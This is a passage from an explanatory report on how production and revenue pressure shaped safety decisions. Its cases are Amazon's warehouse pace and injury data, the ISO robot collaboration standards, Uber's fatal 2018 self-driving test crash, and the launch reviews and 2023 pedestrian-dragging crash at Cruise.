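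The commission could not decide cases for much of the time that followed. It had no quorum for over a year and reviewed nothing in fiscal year 2024, according to Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025). Ajin's case was still on the list in OSHRC's *Commissioners’ Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026), ten years after Elsea's death, and a civil fine that may come so late does little to offset the time a plant saves today.

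A safety case that relies on a written procedure needs evidence that workers follow it. A plant that relies on lockout could compare the number of faults its workers clear inside cells with the number of lockouts they record. If the first number is much larger, the claim that nobody enters a live cell is false, even if every door switch works. The plant could also make the safe method quicker by moving sensors to where workers can reach them from outside the fence, or it could fix whatever causes the faults.

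### Pace and injuries at Amazon

A fence can keep people away from a robot, but it doesn't protect them from the pace of work around it. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, mobile robots carry shelves to workstations, where workers take items off or put them on. These workers have little contact with the moving robots, but they may repeat the same reach and twist thousands of times in a shift.

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), examined injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. In 2023 Amazon recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 4.8 for US warehouses overall. Its rate was nearly double that of other companies' warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

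Amazon says the right comparison is with large warehouses, because these buildings average 1,400 employees. Amazon looks better against the 2023 average for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees, which was 5.4. But Amazon employs nearly 80% of workers in warehouses of that size, so that average mostly reflects its own warehouses.

Amazon also points out that its recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries got faster. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing workers harder. But 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24% higher than in 2017. Measured from 2017, the improvement is about 10%. Injuries can fall across a whole network while deliveries get faster, but a slower pace at a given workstation might still have reduced injuries further.

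In early 2020, Amazon's injury rate dropped by 40% from the year before, and an internal team called Project Soteria tried to find out why. The team analysed 42 variables for about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. At the start of the pandemic, Amazon had stopped disciplining people for working slowly, and the team concluded that this had contributed to the drop. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. The team also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

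The Soteria team asked to keep the pause on discipline and to test more time off. Senior managers refused and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without "negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team then looked for the fastest pace that would not increase injuries, and calculated that people could pick 341 items an hour instead of 282, but only with other large changes, including much more unpaid time off. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted this plan. In 2021 another team, Project Elderwand, calculated how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose. Amazon decided not to impose that limit after testing its effect on "customer experience".

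Amazon replies that its own economists found Soteria's methods flawed and that it never used the study. It describes Elderwand as a trial of forced breaks that proved ineffective. It also cites a case in Washington state, where a judge ruled after six weeks of testimony that the state had not shown Amazon's pace of work was hazardous, and cancelled the citations. Amazon says that decision was upheld on appeal.

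The criticism of Soteria has some merit. Workers who get warnings for being slow may be slow because they are already in pain, in which case the warning didn't cause the injury. Many things besides discipline also changed in the spring of 2020. The committee's interviews also have a weakness, since the 135 workers it spoke to had come forward and may not be typical. But Amazon gave the committee only 285 documents and no emails, which made the company's account harder to check.

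The evidence on how managers decided is stronger than the evidence on what caused the injuries. Amazon's documents record that managers rejected a safety proposal because it might slow work down. Amazon says it never used Soteria, but when it resumed disciplining slow workers in October 2020, it applied the policy to the slowest 3%, the same share the team had proposed, instead of the slowest 5% as before. It later went back to 5%. The change to 3% may have had another cause.

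### Robots without fences

Fences take up floor space, and a factory has to rebuild them whenever it moves a robot. They also rule out jobs that a person and a robot could share, such as fastening a heavy part while the robot holds it. Small manufacturers that often change products had particular reason to want a light arm they could bolt to a bench and reprogram in an afternoon. The Danish company Universal Robots sold its first such arm in 2008.

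The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 allowed people and robots to share a space but left much of the detail to a later document. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial safety equipment, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 came out in 2016 to fill that gap. By then, fence-free robots had been on sale for eight years.

ISO/TS 15066 gives four methods for working without a fence. The robot can stop whenever a person enters the shared space, move only when a person guides it by hand, keep a safe distance with the help of sensors, or limit its speed and force so that a collision does no serious harm. The last method differs most from a fence, because it accepts that the robot may hit someone. Its central formula gives the highest speed at which it may do so:

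v = F/√(μk)

The table defines the symbols and gives values for a robot that bumps into someone's chest. The moving parts of its arm have a mass of 20 kg, and it carries a 5 kg load.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person | To be calculated |
| F | Highest permitted force on that part of the body | 280 newtons |
| k | Stiffness of that part of the body, treated as a spring | 25,000 newtons per metre |
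| μ | Combined effective mass of the robot and the body part | 10.9 kg |

The formula assumes that a spring absorbs all of the collision's energy, ½μv². At the peak force F, the spring has stored F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the formula.

To find μ, the designer first adds half the mass of the arm's moving parts to the load, which gives the robot an effective mass of 10 + 5 = 15 kg. The specification sets the chest's effective mass at 40 kg. Then 1/μ = 1/15 + 1/40, so μ is 10.9 kg. The highest speed is 280/√(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 metres per second.

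A heavier robot has to move more slowly. With 200 kg of moving parts and a 20 kg load, the limit falls to 0.32 metres per second. A wall behind the person also lowers the limit. For the smaller robot, μ rises to the full 15 kg because the person can't recoil, and the permitted force drops to 140 newtons because the robot may trap them. The same formula then gives a limit of 0.23 metres per second, and the robot must also stop pushing.

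The specification limits pressure as well as force, because a sharp corner concentrates force on a small area. The pressure limits draw on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 100 volunteers until they reported pain. Designers have to prevent contact with the face and other sensitive areas wherever they reasonably can. They also have to measure the forces on the finished installation, because real bodies don't behave like simple springs.

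These limits create a new kind of production pressure. A fenced arm might cover a metre in half a second, while the robot in the example needs nearly two seconds. A factory that bought the robot to save space may find it too slow for the line. Someone could then raise the speed in the software, which is easier than removing a fence and much harder for an inspector to notice. Switching to a gripper with sharper edges can also make the robot dangerous, even if the arm is unchanged.

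### What the 2025 revision changed

ISO replaced the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 in early 2025. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build them into working cells. The new edition includes the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), so the rules for robots with and without fences are now in one standard.

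The revision also treats safety as a property of the whole application. A robot that limits its own force may be harmless carrying a sponge but dangerous carrying a knife. The 2011 edition covered the "robot system", which only implied the workpiece, the intended use and the safeguards. The new edition covers them explicitly, according to an interview in Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The interviewee argues that clearer wording makes competition fairer, because companies that claim to meet the standard now have to meet the same baseline. This could slightly reduce commercial pressure, since a careful integrator is less likely to lose a contract to one that interprets a vague requirement loosely.

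Part 1 now divides robots into two classes and sets functional safety requirements for each, according to a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Class I covers small robots with little force, and the standard specifies how to test their maximum force. The revision also adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. For example, an attacker who can change a speed limit can invalidate the calculation above without touching the robot.

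The new edition came 14 years after the last. Experts from more than 20 countries spent close to eight years on it, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026). The work must have begun around 2017, six years after the 2011 edition and shortly after ISO/TS 15066 appeared in 2016. That specification had dealt with the most urgent gap, so a full revision was probably less pressing. Agreement among so many countries also takes time, especially on a standard that affects what their manufacturers can sell.

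The United States adopted the revision later in 2025 as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. *What's New in the ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* (Schirn, 2025) describes it as harmonised with the international text. The standard is still designed around industrial arms, and does not settle how to make a walking robot safe when it may fall over if its power is cut.

### Whether robots make work safer overall

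Deaths from industrial robots are rare. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41, or about 1.6 a year. Most involved stationary robots that struck a worker while moving under their own power, and many of these happened during maintenance. The deaths of Urada and Elsea fit this pattern.

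The count is probably too low, because Layne searched death records for words related to robots and would have missed any that described the machine differently. It also doesn't measure the risk to people who enter robot cells, since the records don't show how many people do so or how often. Fences could keep the total low by keeping most workers out, even if the few who go behind them face a high risk.

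Robots may also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous jobs. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, compared US areas where industry had adopted robots to different degrees. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced annual injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers, which is large compared with the 2023 rate of 4.8 for US warehouses. In Germany, where they could follow the same people over time, greater exposure to robots led to less physically demanding work and less disability.

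The same study found more deaths from drugs and alcohol in US areas with more exposure to robots, possibly because robots had displaced workers or made their jobs less secure. Job losses could also explain part of the fall in injuries, because a worker replaced by a robot in a dangerous job no longer appears in the injury figures, whatever happens to them afterwards.

Warehouse robots have a more mixed effect on injuries. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon fulfilment centres with and without robots and found about 40% fewer severe injuries in the robotic centres but 77% more of the less severe ones. A plausible explanation is that the robots spare workers long walks and some heavy lifting but leave them standing in one place, repeating the same movements more quickly.

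Whether such a warehouse is safer depends on which injuries one counts. Suppose a site without robots has four severe and three less severe injuries per 100 workers each year. Applying the two percentages gives 2.4 severe and 5.3 less severe injuries, so the total rises from 7 to 7.7. The company could truthfully report that robots had made the site safer, even though more workers were getting hurt. Using robots doesn't make this increase inevitable, because the company also decides how many items each person has to pick in an hour.

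## How deadlines and mileage goals shaped Uber's test cars

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. The car was earning no money and had no passengers, only a safety driver. It was driving test miles for Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), a division of more than 1,000 people. Even without revenue, a test programme can have output targets. ATG's managers wanted more cars on the road and longer distances between human interventions, and they were preparing a ride for Uber's new chief executive.

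The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash using the car's data and camera footage and interviews with staff. The timeline below comes from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. It was travelling at 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before impact. The sensors worked, but the software never correctly identified her or predicted her path.

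| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
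| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the type changed. As a result, although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software kept treating her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It could have predicted that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

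The software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds before impact it no longer could. Uber's engineers had programmed it to treat a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver a chance to take over. It did not alert the driver at the start of that second.

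When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The safety driver looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### What braking could have achieved

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Its recorded speeds imply that it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. For a car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed u, the speed v after a distance d is given by:

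v² = u² − 2ad

With a = 7 m/s², v is about 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph.

Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up greatly changes this result. At 5 m/s³, the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than it has before reaching Herzberg. After t seconds it has slowed by 2.5t² metres per second and travelled 19.3t − 0.83t³ metres, so it reaches her after about 1.23 seconds, still doing 35 mph.

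| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (the limits at the time) | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (the build-up limit Uber adopted later) | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately (what police found the car could do on that road) | Stops less than 2 metres short |

These figures assume that the brakes respond without delay and that Herzberg is at the same point when the car arrives. But braking at 7 m/s² would have given her an extra 0.4 seconds to move, so the car might have struck her differently or missed her. The 35 mph figure also leaves out the fact that the car was already slowing gently for a turn. Including that would reduce the figure to about 31 mph.

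Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only modestly in this crash. The failure to predict Herzberg's path mattered more. To stop within both of its braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment the software still classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

### The safeguards Uber removed

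The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

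Uber had a genuine technical reason, but the problem could be solved. Before it resumed testing nine months after the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority. It could have done this before testing at 45 mph on city streets. The NTSB did not explain in its findings why Uber didn't, so there is no good reason to attribute this decision to commercial pressure.

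In the autumn of 2017, Uber also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until then, a safety driver had watched the road while a colleague logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet that made logging simpler and gave both jobs to the safety driver. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. The same staff could run up to twice as many cars.

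The second person in the car had helped keep watch and had given the driver a reason to follow the rules. Uber had encouraged its test staff to report colleagues who broke safety rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*, but a driver working alone had no colleague in the car to report her.

On the night of the crash, the safety driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log shows no activity. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to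 react and prevent the crash.

A camera inside the car recorded where the driver was looking, but Uber's supervisors rarely checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks they did make caught 18 safety drivers using phones. Company rules called for dismissal, but Uber dismissed only nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's footage before the crash.

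Uber should have expected lapses of attention, because people are bad at watching a machine that usually works. The driver had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times. Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, was then aiming for 13 miles between interventions, so even a car that met the target would need help a little less than once per lap. At that rate, a driver's attention can wander between interventions, though the car still needs help far too often to be safe without an attentive driver.

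### Smooth rides and false alarms

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in the summer of 2017. He considered closing the self-driving division before deciding that Uber needed it, according to New York Times reporting that Boing Boing (2018) quoted. The team in Arizona saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress. At a large company, the chief executive decides whether a division keeps its funding, much as investors do for a start-up.

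In late 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former ATG employees and reviewed internal emails. The employees said that ATG's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would cancel the project and planned to impress him with a ride around April 2018, followed by a big demonstration at the end of the year. In November 2017, a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in the year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were switching off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. A few weeks later, they restored some of its ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

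The two emails are connected by Uber's measure of miles between "bad experiences," as well as by their dates. Uber had used this measure since at least early 2017 and counted harsh braking as a bad experience, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. Suppressing hard braking would therefore improve the score whether or not the car became safer. However, the measure was in use before Khosrowshahi joined Uber, so it wasn't created to please him.

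The engineers' email gave a safety reason. Braking hard for something that wasn't there could cause a crash if neither the safety driver nor the drivers behind reacted in time. Uber gave the NTSB a similar explanation. Being hit from behind was a real risk. ATG recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Some of these may have followed needless braking.

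However, this reasoning relied on an alert safety driver to handle real hazards, and Uber had removed the second person from its cars only weeks earlier. Either change might have been defensible without the other. A safety case would have exposed the conflict, because Uber would have needed evidence that the driver would take over, and the camera footage would have contradicted that claim. ATG had no formal safety plan. Uber argued that its policies and engineering practices together amounted to one (The Verge, 2019), but separate policies are unlikely to reveal that one safeguard depends on another.

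Employees also told Business Insider that bonuses for reaching milestones quickly encouraged bad behaviour. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them. Safety drivers received separate bonuses for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, and the driver in the crash had earned one for the last quarter of 2017. Milestone bonuses may have influenced the people who designed and approved the software, but they don't explain what happened inside the car.

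### Miles and interventions

In March 2018, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to about 100 pages of company documents described in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California, and Lee (2018) put Cruise's figure at 1,250.

These comparisons exaggerate the gap. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, left out thousands of routine handovers that it considered unrelated to safety, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Even so, Uber was missing its own target and planned to launch a driverless taxi service in Arizona by December. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, notes that many observers thought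 Uber's future depended on removing the cost of drivers, since it was losing large amounts of money and preparing to go public.

A target for miles between interventions also gives staff a reason to intervene less, because a safety driver who takes over early as a precaution makes the figure worse. After the Tempe crash, Uber acknowledged that some of its progress measures had created "perverse incentives". There is no evidence that these incentives affected the driver in that crash, who was not watching the road closely enough to decide whether to take over early.

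Uber's choice of Arizona made it easier to add miles. California had stopped Uber's tests in San Francisco because the company lacked a permit. Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car, or to disclose how often that person had to intervene. The Phoenix area had become Uber's main test site because of its "favorable regulatory environment" and good weather, according to an internal document described in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, a New York Times article reposted on Dailymotion. Uber had more than 150 cars and 400 employees there. The NTSB later counted Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing factor in the crash and recommended that the state review companies' safety plans before allowing tests.

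### A warning five days earlier

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, emailed the head of the division, the head of software and five other executives and lawyers. He warned that the software was dangerous and that safety drivers lacked proper training, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. He wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February and that the cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles. He also urged Uber to put two people back in each car, The Verge (2018) reported.

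Miller left Uber that month and later worked for a company developing driver-assistance systems for trucks, so he may have had an interest in criticising Uber when he later spoke about it. But he wrote the email before the crash, so hindsight could not have influenced it. The Information also checked his claims with current and former employees, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018).

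Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with Uber's records. Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February, while ATG listed only 37 incidents in self-driving mode over a year and a half. He may have been counting minor scrapes and damage that happened while people were driving. There is some support for his complaint that Uber kept drivers who repeatedly made mistakes, since the company retrained half of those it caught using phones.

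An email that arrived five days before the crash shows that a manager had told executives about the risk of using one driver while they still had time to change course, though five days gives little time to judge their response. The email is weak evidence of why they had made their decisions months earlier.

### How far commercial pressure explains the crash

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers, and inadequate protection against lapses of attention contributed. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture" and did not name commercial pressure as a cause.

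Visual Expert, a site on human factors, criticises the NTSB for explaining at length why people fail at this kind of monitoring and then naming the driver as the sole probable cause. The criticism has merit, because replacing her would have left the same weakness in place. But she was streaming a television show, which is worse than ordinary inattention, and she knew company rules forbade using a phone.

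"Safety culture" describes how a company manages risk but doesn't explain why it manages risk that way. Pressure and inexperience are both possible explanations. ATG's head of operations was also its safety manager, with no background in safety management. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, suggested in a separate statement that Uber removed the second person because testing was going so well that the company became complacent. That fits poorly with Uber's own documents, which describe cars struggling to drive 13 miles without help.

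The case for commercial pressure is much stronger for some decisions than for others.

| Decision | Reason Uber gave | Evidence of commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Use one person per car | To run more test cars | Strong: Uber's own explanation to investigators |
| Test mainly in Arizona | Light regulation and good weather | Strong: an internal document |
| Suppress emergency braking | To avoid dangerous false alarms | Moderate: insiders' accounts, supported by emails and timing |
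| Switch off Volvo's braking | Radar interference and conflicting commands | Weak: only the general hurry to make progress |

The change to one person per car is the best evidence of commercial pressure because it doesn't depend on guesses about motives. Uber wanted to run more cars, and the NTSB found that the change removed a safeguard and made the driver's job harder. A colleague in the next seat would probably have mattered on the night of the crash, since the driver would have found it much harder to watch television. Uber may have believed that the tablet made one person enough, but supervisors could have tested that belief by watching the footage. Some employees had also raised safety concerns about the change.

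The engineers' email is better evidence of why they suppressed braking than their colleagues' later suspicions, though the stated and suspected motives could both have played a part. A change that promised fewer false alarms and a smoother ride would have met less resistance than one that made the ride worse, especially with a demonstration approaching.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May and commissioned internal and external reviews.

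When testing resumed on December 20, 2018, each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber's software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber had removed the one-second delay, and the car would brake hard even if braking could only reduce the force of a crash.

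In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. That result may not hold at 45 mph, where the car has to react to objects much further away.

Uber set up a safety department that was independent of the development and testing teams, and let any employee request a halt to testing. It expected to need four to five years to put a full safety management system in place. But ATG was still under pressure to show results. At a meeting in September 2018, its senior leaders were told that the division had to stage a prominent public demonstration by 2019, according to internal documents that Business Insider reviewed. When the cars returned to the road in December 2018, they drove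 only on a one-mile loop near ATG's headquarters in Pittsburgh.

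## How growth targets weakened Cruise's launch reviews

Unlike Uber's test program, Cruise, the driverless taxi company about 80% owned by General Motors (GM), had ambitious revenue targets. In 2021 GM forecast to investors that Cruise would bring in $50 billion by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Mary Barra's $280 Billion Goal Confronts a Litany of GM Hurdles*. The next year Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, set a nearer goal of $1 billion by 2025. Jin, who covered his speech for Reuters, noted that GM was investing twice that much, about $2 billion, in the loss-making company each year. At that rate of spending, Cruise would still have lost money after meeting the goal.

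Cruise's internal goal was to reach $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023, a person who worked there told Mathews (2024) in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup…*. Cruise had 400 taxis in San Francisco at its peak. To earn the whole sum with those cars, it would have needed more than $1,000 a day from each, or nearly 70 rides at $15. Cruise therefore needed more cars and more cities. It announced plans that year to launch in a dozen new markets, according to Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader*. It also hoped to have 60,000 of its purpose-built shuttles by 2026.

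Vogt told executives that Cruise had to win customers in big cities before Waymo did, as Uber had done in its race with Lyft. Vogt's belief in this comparison gave Cruise a reason to hurry. A former employee described to Mathews a constant sense that GM was watching and expected results, and that Waymo was better.

### A dozen green measures

Cruise held a Launch Readiness Review before it extended its operating hours, added vehicles or entered a new area. About a dozen measures had to be "green" before the expansion could go ahead. Cruise's revenue targets depended on these expansions, so any measure that was not green delayed income as well as the launch.

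Two people familiar with the reviews told Bloomberg that Vogt began softening the measures to get ahead of Waymo. For example, Cruise's cars occasionally drove through caution tape around construction sites or safety zones, and Vogt decided this was tolerable if it was rare. That could be reasonable if someone had worked out how often a car can cross the tape before it hits a worker, but Bloomberg's sources mentioned no such calculation.

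A few exceptions can greatly weaken a rule that every measure must be green. Suppose a car that isn't ready has an 80% chance of scoring green on each of twelve independent measures. It will score green on all twelve only 7% of the time. If the chief executive can overlook one red measure, the car will pass the review 27% of the time, and if he can overlook two, it will pass 56% of the time. Real measures overlap, so the effect would be smaller in practice.

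In its annual report for 2022, GM told investors that Cruise wanted to deliver its service as soon as possible but that "safety will continue to be the gating metric". The passage appears in the investigation report that Cruise (2024) later filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. If the insiders are right, launches did have to pass a safety review, but the person under the most pressure to expand could approve them.

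Vogt's predecessor, Dan Ammann, had postponed Cruise's original plan to start a taxi service by the end of 2019. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, dismissed him in late 2021 after disagreements over strategy and over whether to list Cruise on the stock market. When Vogt resigned in November 2023, some staff circulated a picture of a T-shirt with the words "Dan Was Right". But Cruise had already begun driverless rides in San Francisco under Ammann, in September 2021, although it didn't charge for them until June 2022.

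The accounts of the reviews also differ. One person told Mathews that Vogt was basically making deployment decisions "on the fly at night" in 2023. Another said Cruise had "thoroughly tested" the cars before it launched paid service in 2022, in billions of miles of simulation, on private tracks and over tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. That person also recalled Cruise shrinking or stopping the fleet over small problems. Both accounts could be right, because a company may test its first few cars carefully and then become less careful as it expands.

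Neither Bloomberg nor Mathews cites the review records, so the claim that Vogt softened the reviews rests on testimony. Bloomberg's article also appeared in the week he resigned, when GM and his former subordinates had reason to blame him. But in May 2022, well before he resigned, an anonymous employee wrote to the utilities commission that the service wasn't ready and that cars regularly stopped and became stranded, sometimes in clusters, according to GM Authority's *Whistleblower Claims GM's Cruise Robotaxi Service Wasn't Ready For Launch* (2022).

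Other warnings were public. In June 2022 a crash in San Francisco injured two people, and Cruise later recalled 80 vehicles to update their software. That month a dozen of its cars stopped and blocked an intersection, and some managers questioned whether to expand. By September, Vogt was promising service in Phoenix and Austin within 90 days and saying the technology was "no longer the main bottleneck". In January 2023 San Francisco's transport officials asked the state to slow the expansion. According to Fortune (2023), Vogt called the statistics in such letters "backwards".

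In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge fares at all hours. A week later, one of its taxis failed to yield to a fire truck with its lights and siren on, and the two collided. California's DMV had Cruise halve its active fleet. Cruise kept planning launches in Los Angeles and other cities, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

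### The crash of October 2, 2023

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise taxi was waiting at a red light on San Francisco's Market Street, beside a human-driven Nissan. Koopman reconstructed what followed from the two investigation reports Cruise commissioned. The times below count from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman enters the far crosswalk against the signal. The taxi is moving at 5.5 mph. |
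| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi has accelerated to 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. The taxi is moving at 17.6 mph. |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The taxi is moving at 18.4 mph. |
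| −0.25 | The software commands the taxi to brake and steer. The taxi is moving at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on. |

The taxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect them. Koopman thinks the taxi may have broken this law. The extra speed also left less time to react if anything went wrong.

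The software then tracked the woman and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. When the Nissan hit her, the taxi was roughly 23 metres from the point where it would also hit her. Even after a one-second delay, braking at a gentle 2 m/s² would have stopped the taxi in time. Some human drivers would have braked on seeing someone struck in the next lane.

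When she landed in the taxi's lane, she was 21.5 feet away. A car travelling at 18.4 mph needs about 14 feet to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. To stop in time, the software had to apply the brakes within 0.28 seconds, assuming that she stayed where she landed and that the brakes responded at once. It took 0.53 seconds to command them, and they then needed time to build up force, so the taxi slowed by only 0.5 mph before impact. Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to analyse the crash, also found that the taxi could have avoided her if it had braked immediately.

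### The "minimal risk condition"

Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after a frontal impact with a person, but to pull out of traffic after a side impact. The software determined the type of impact from the positions of objects tracked just before it. But the taxi's body hid most of the woman from its laser sensors, which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and directed the car to pull over.

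Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". The name is misleading because the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk may not be the lowest possible, and reaching that state may not be safe. Pulling over makes sense when a car's sensor fails on a busy road, where a stationary car might cause another crash. But after a car hits a person, the safest place for it to stop may be where it already is.

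The taxi restarted 0.05 seconds after it stopped, so nobody had a chance to intervene. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the woman. One of its side cameras could see her lower legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise them. The car eventually stopped because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise also identified a mapping error as a contributing factor, because the software didn't register that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

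Waiting for the remote staff would have briefly blocked the lane. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to move at once because the city and the public had criticised them for blocking traffic. Cruise needed official permission to expand, so stranded cars could also cost it money. The explanation is plausible, but it does not appear in the published parts of the investigation.

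### What Cruise told regulators

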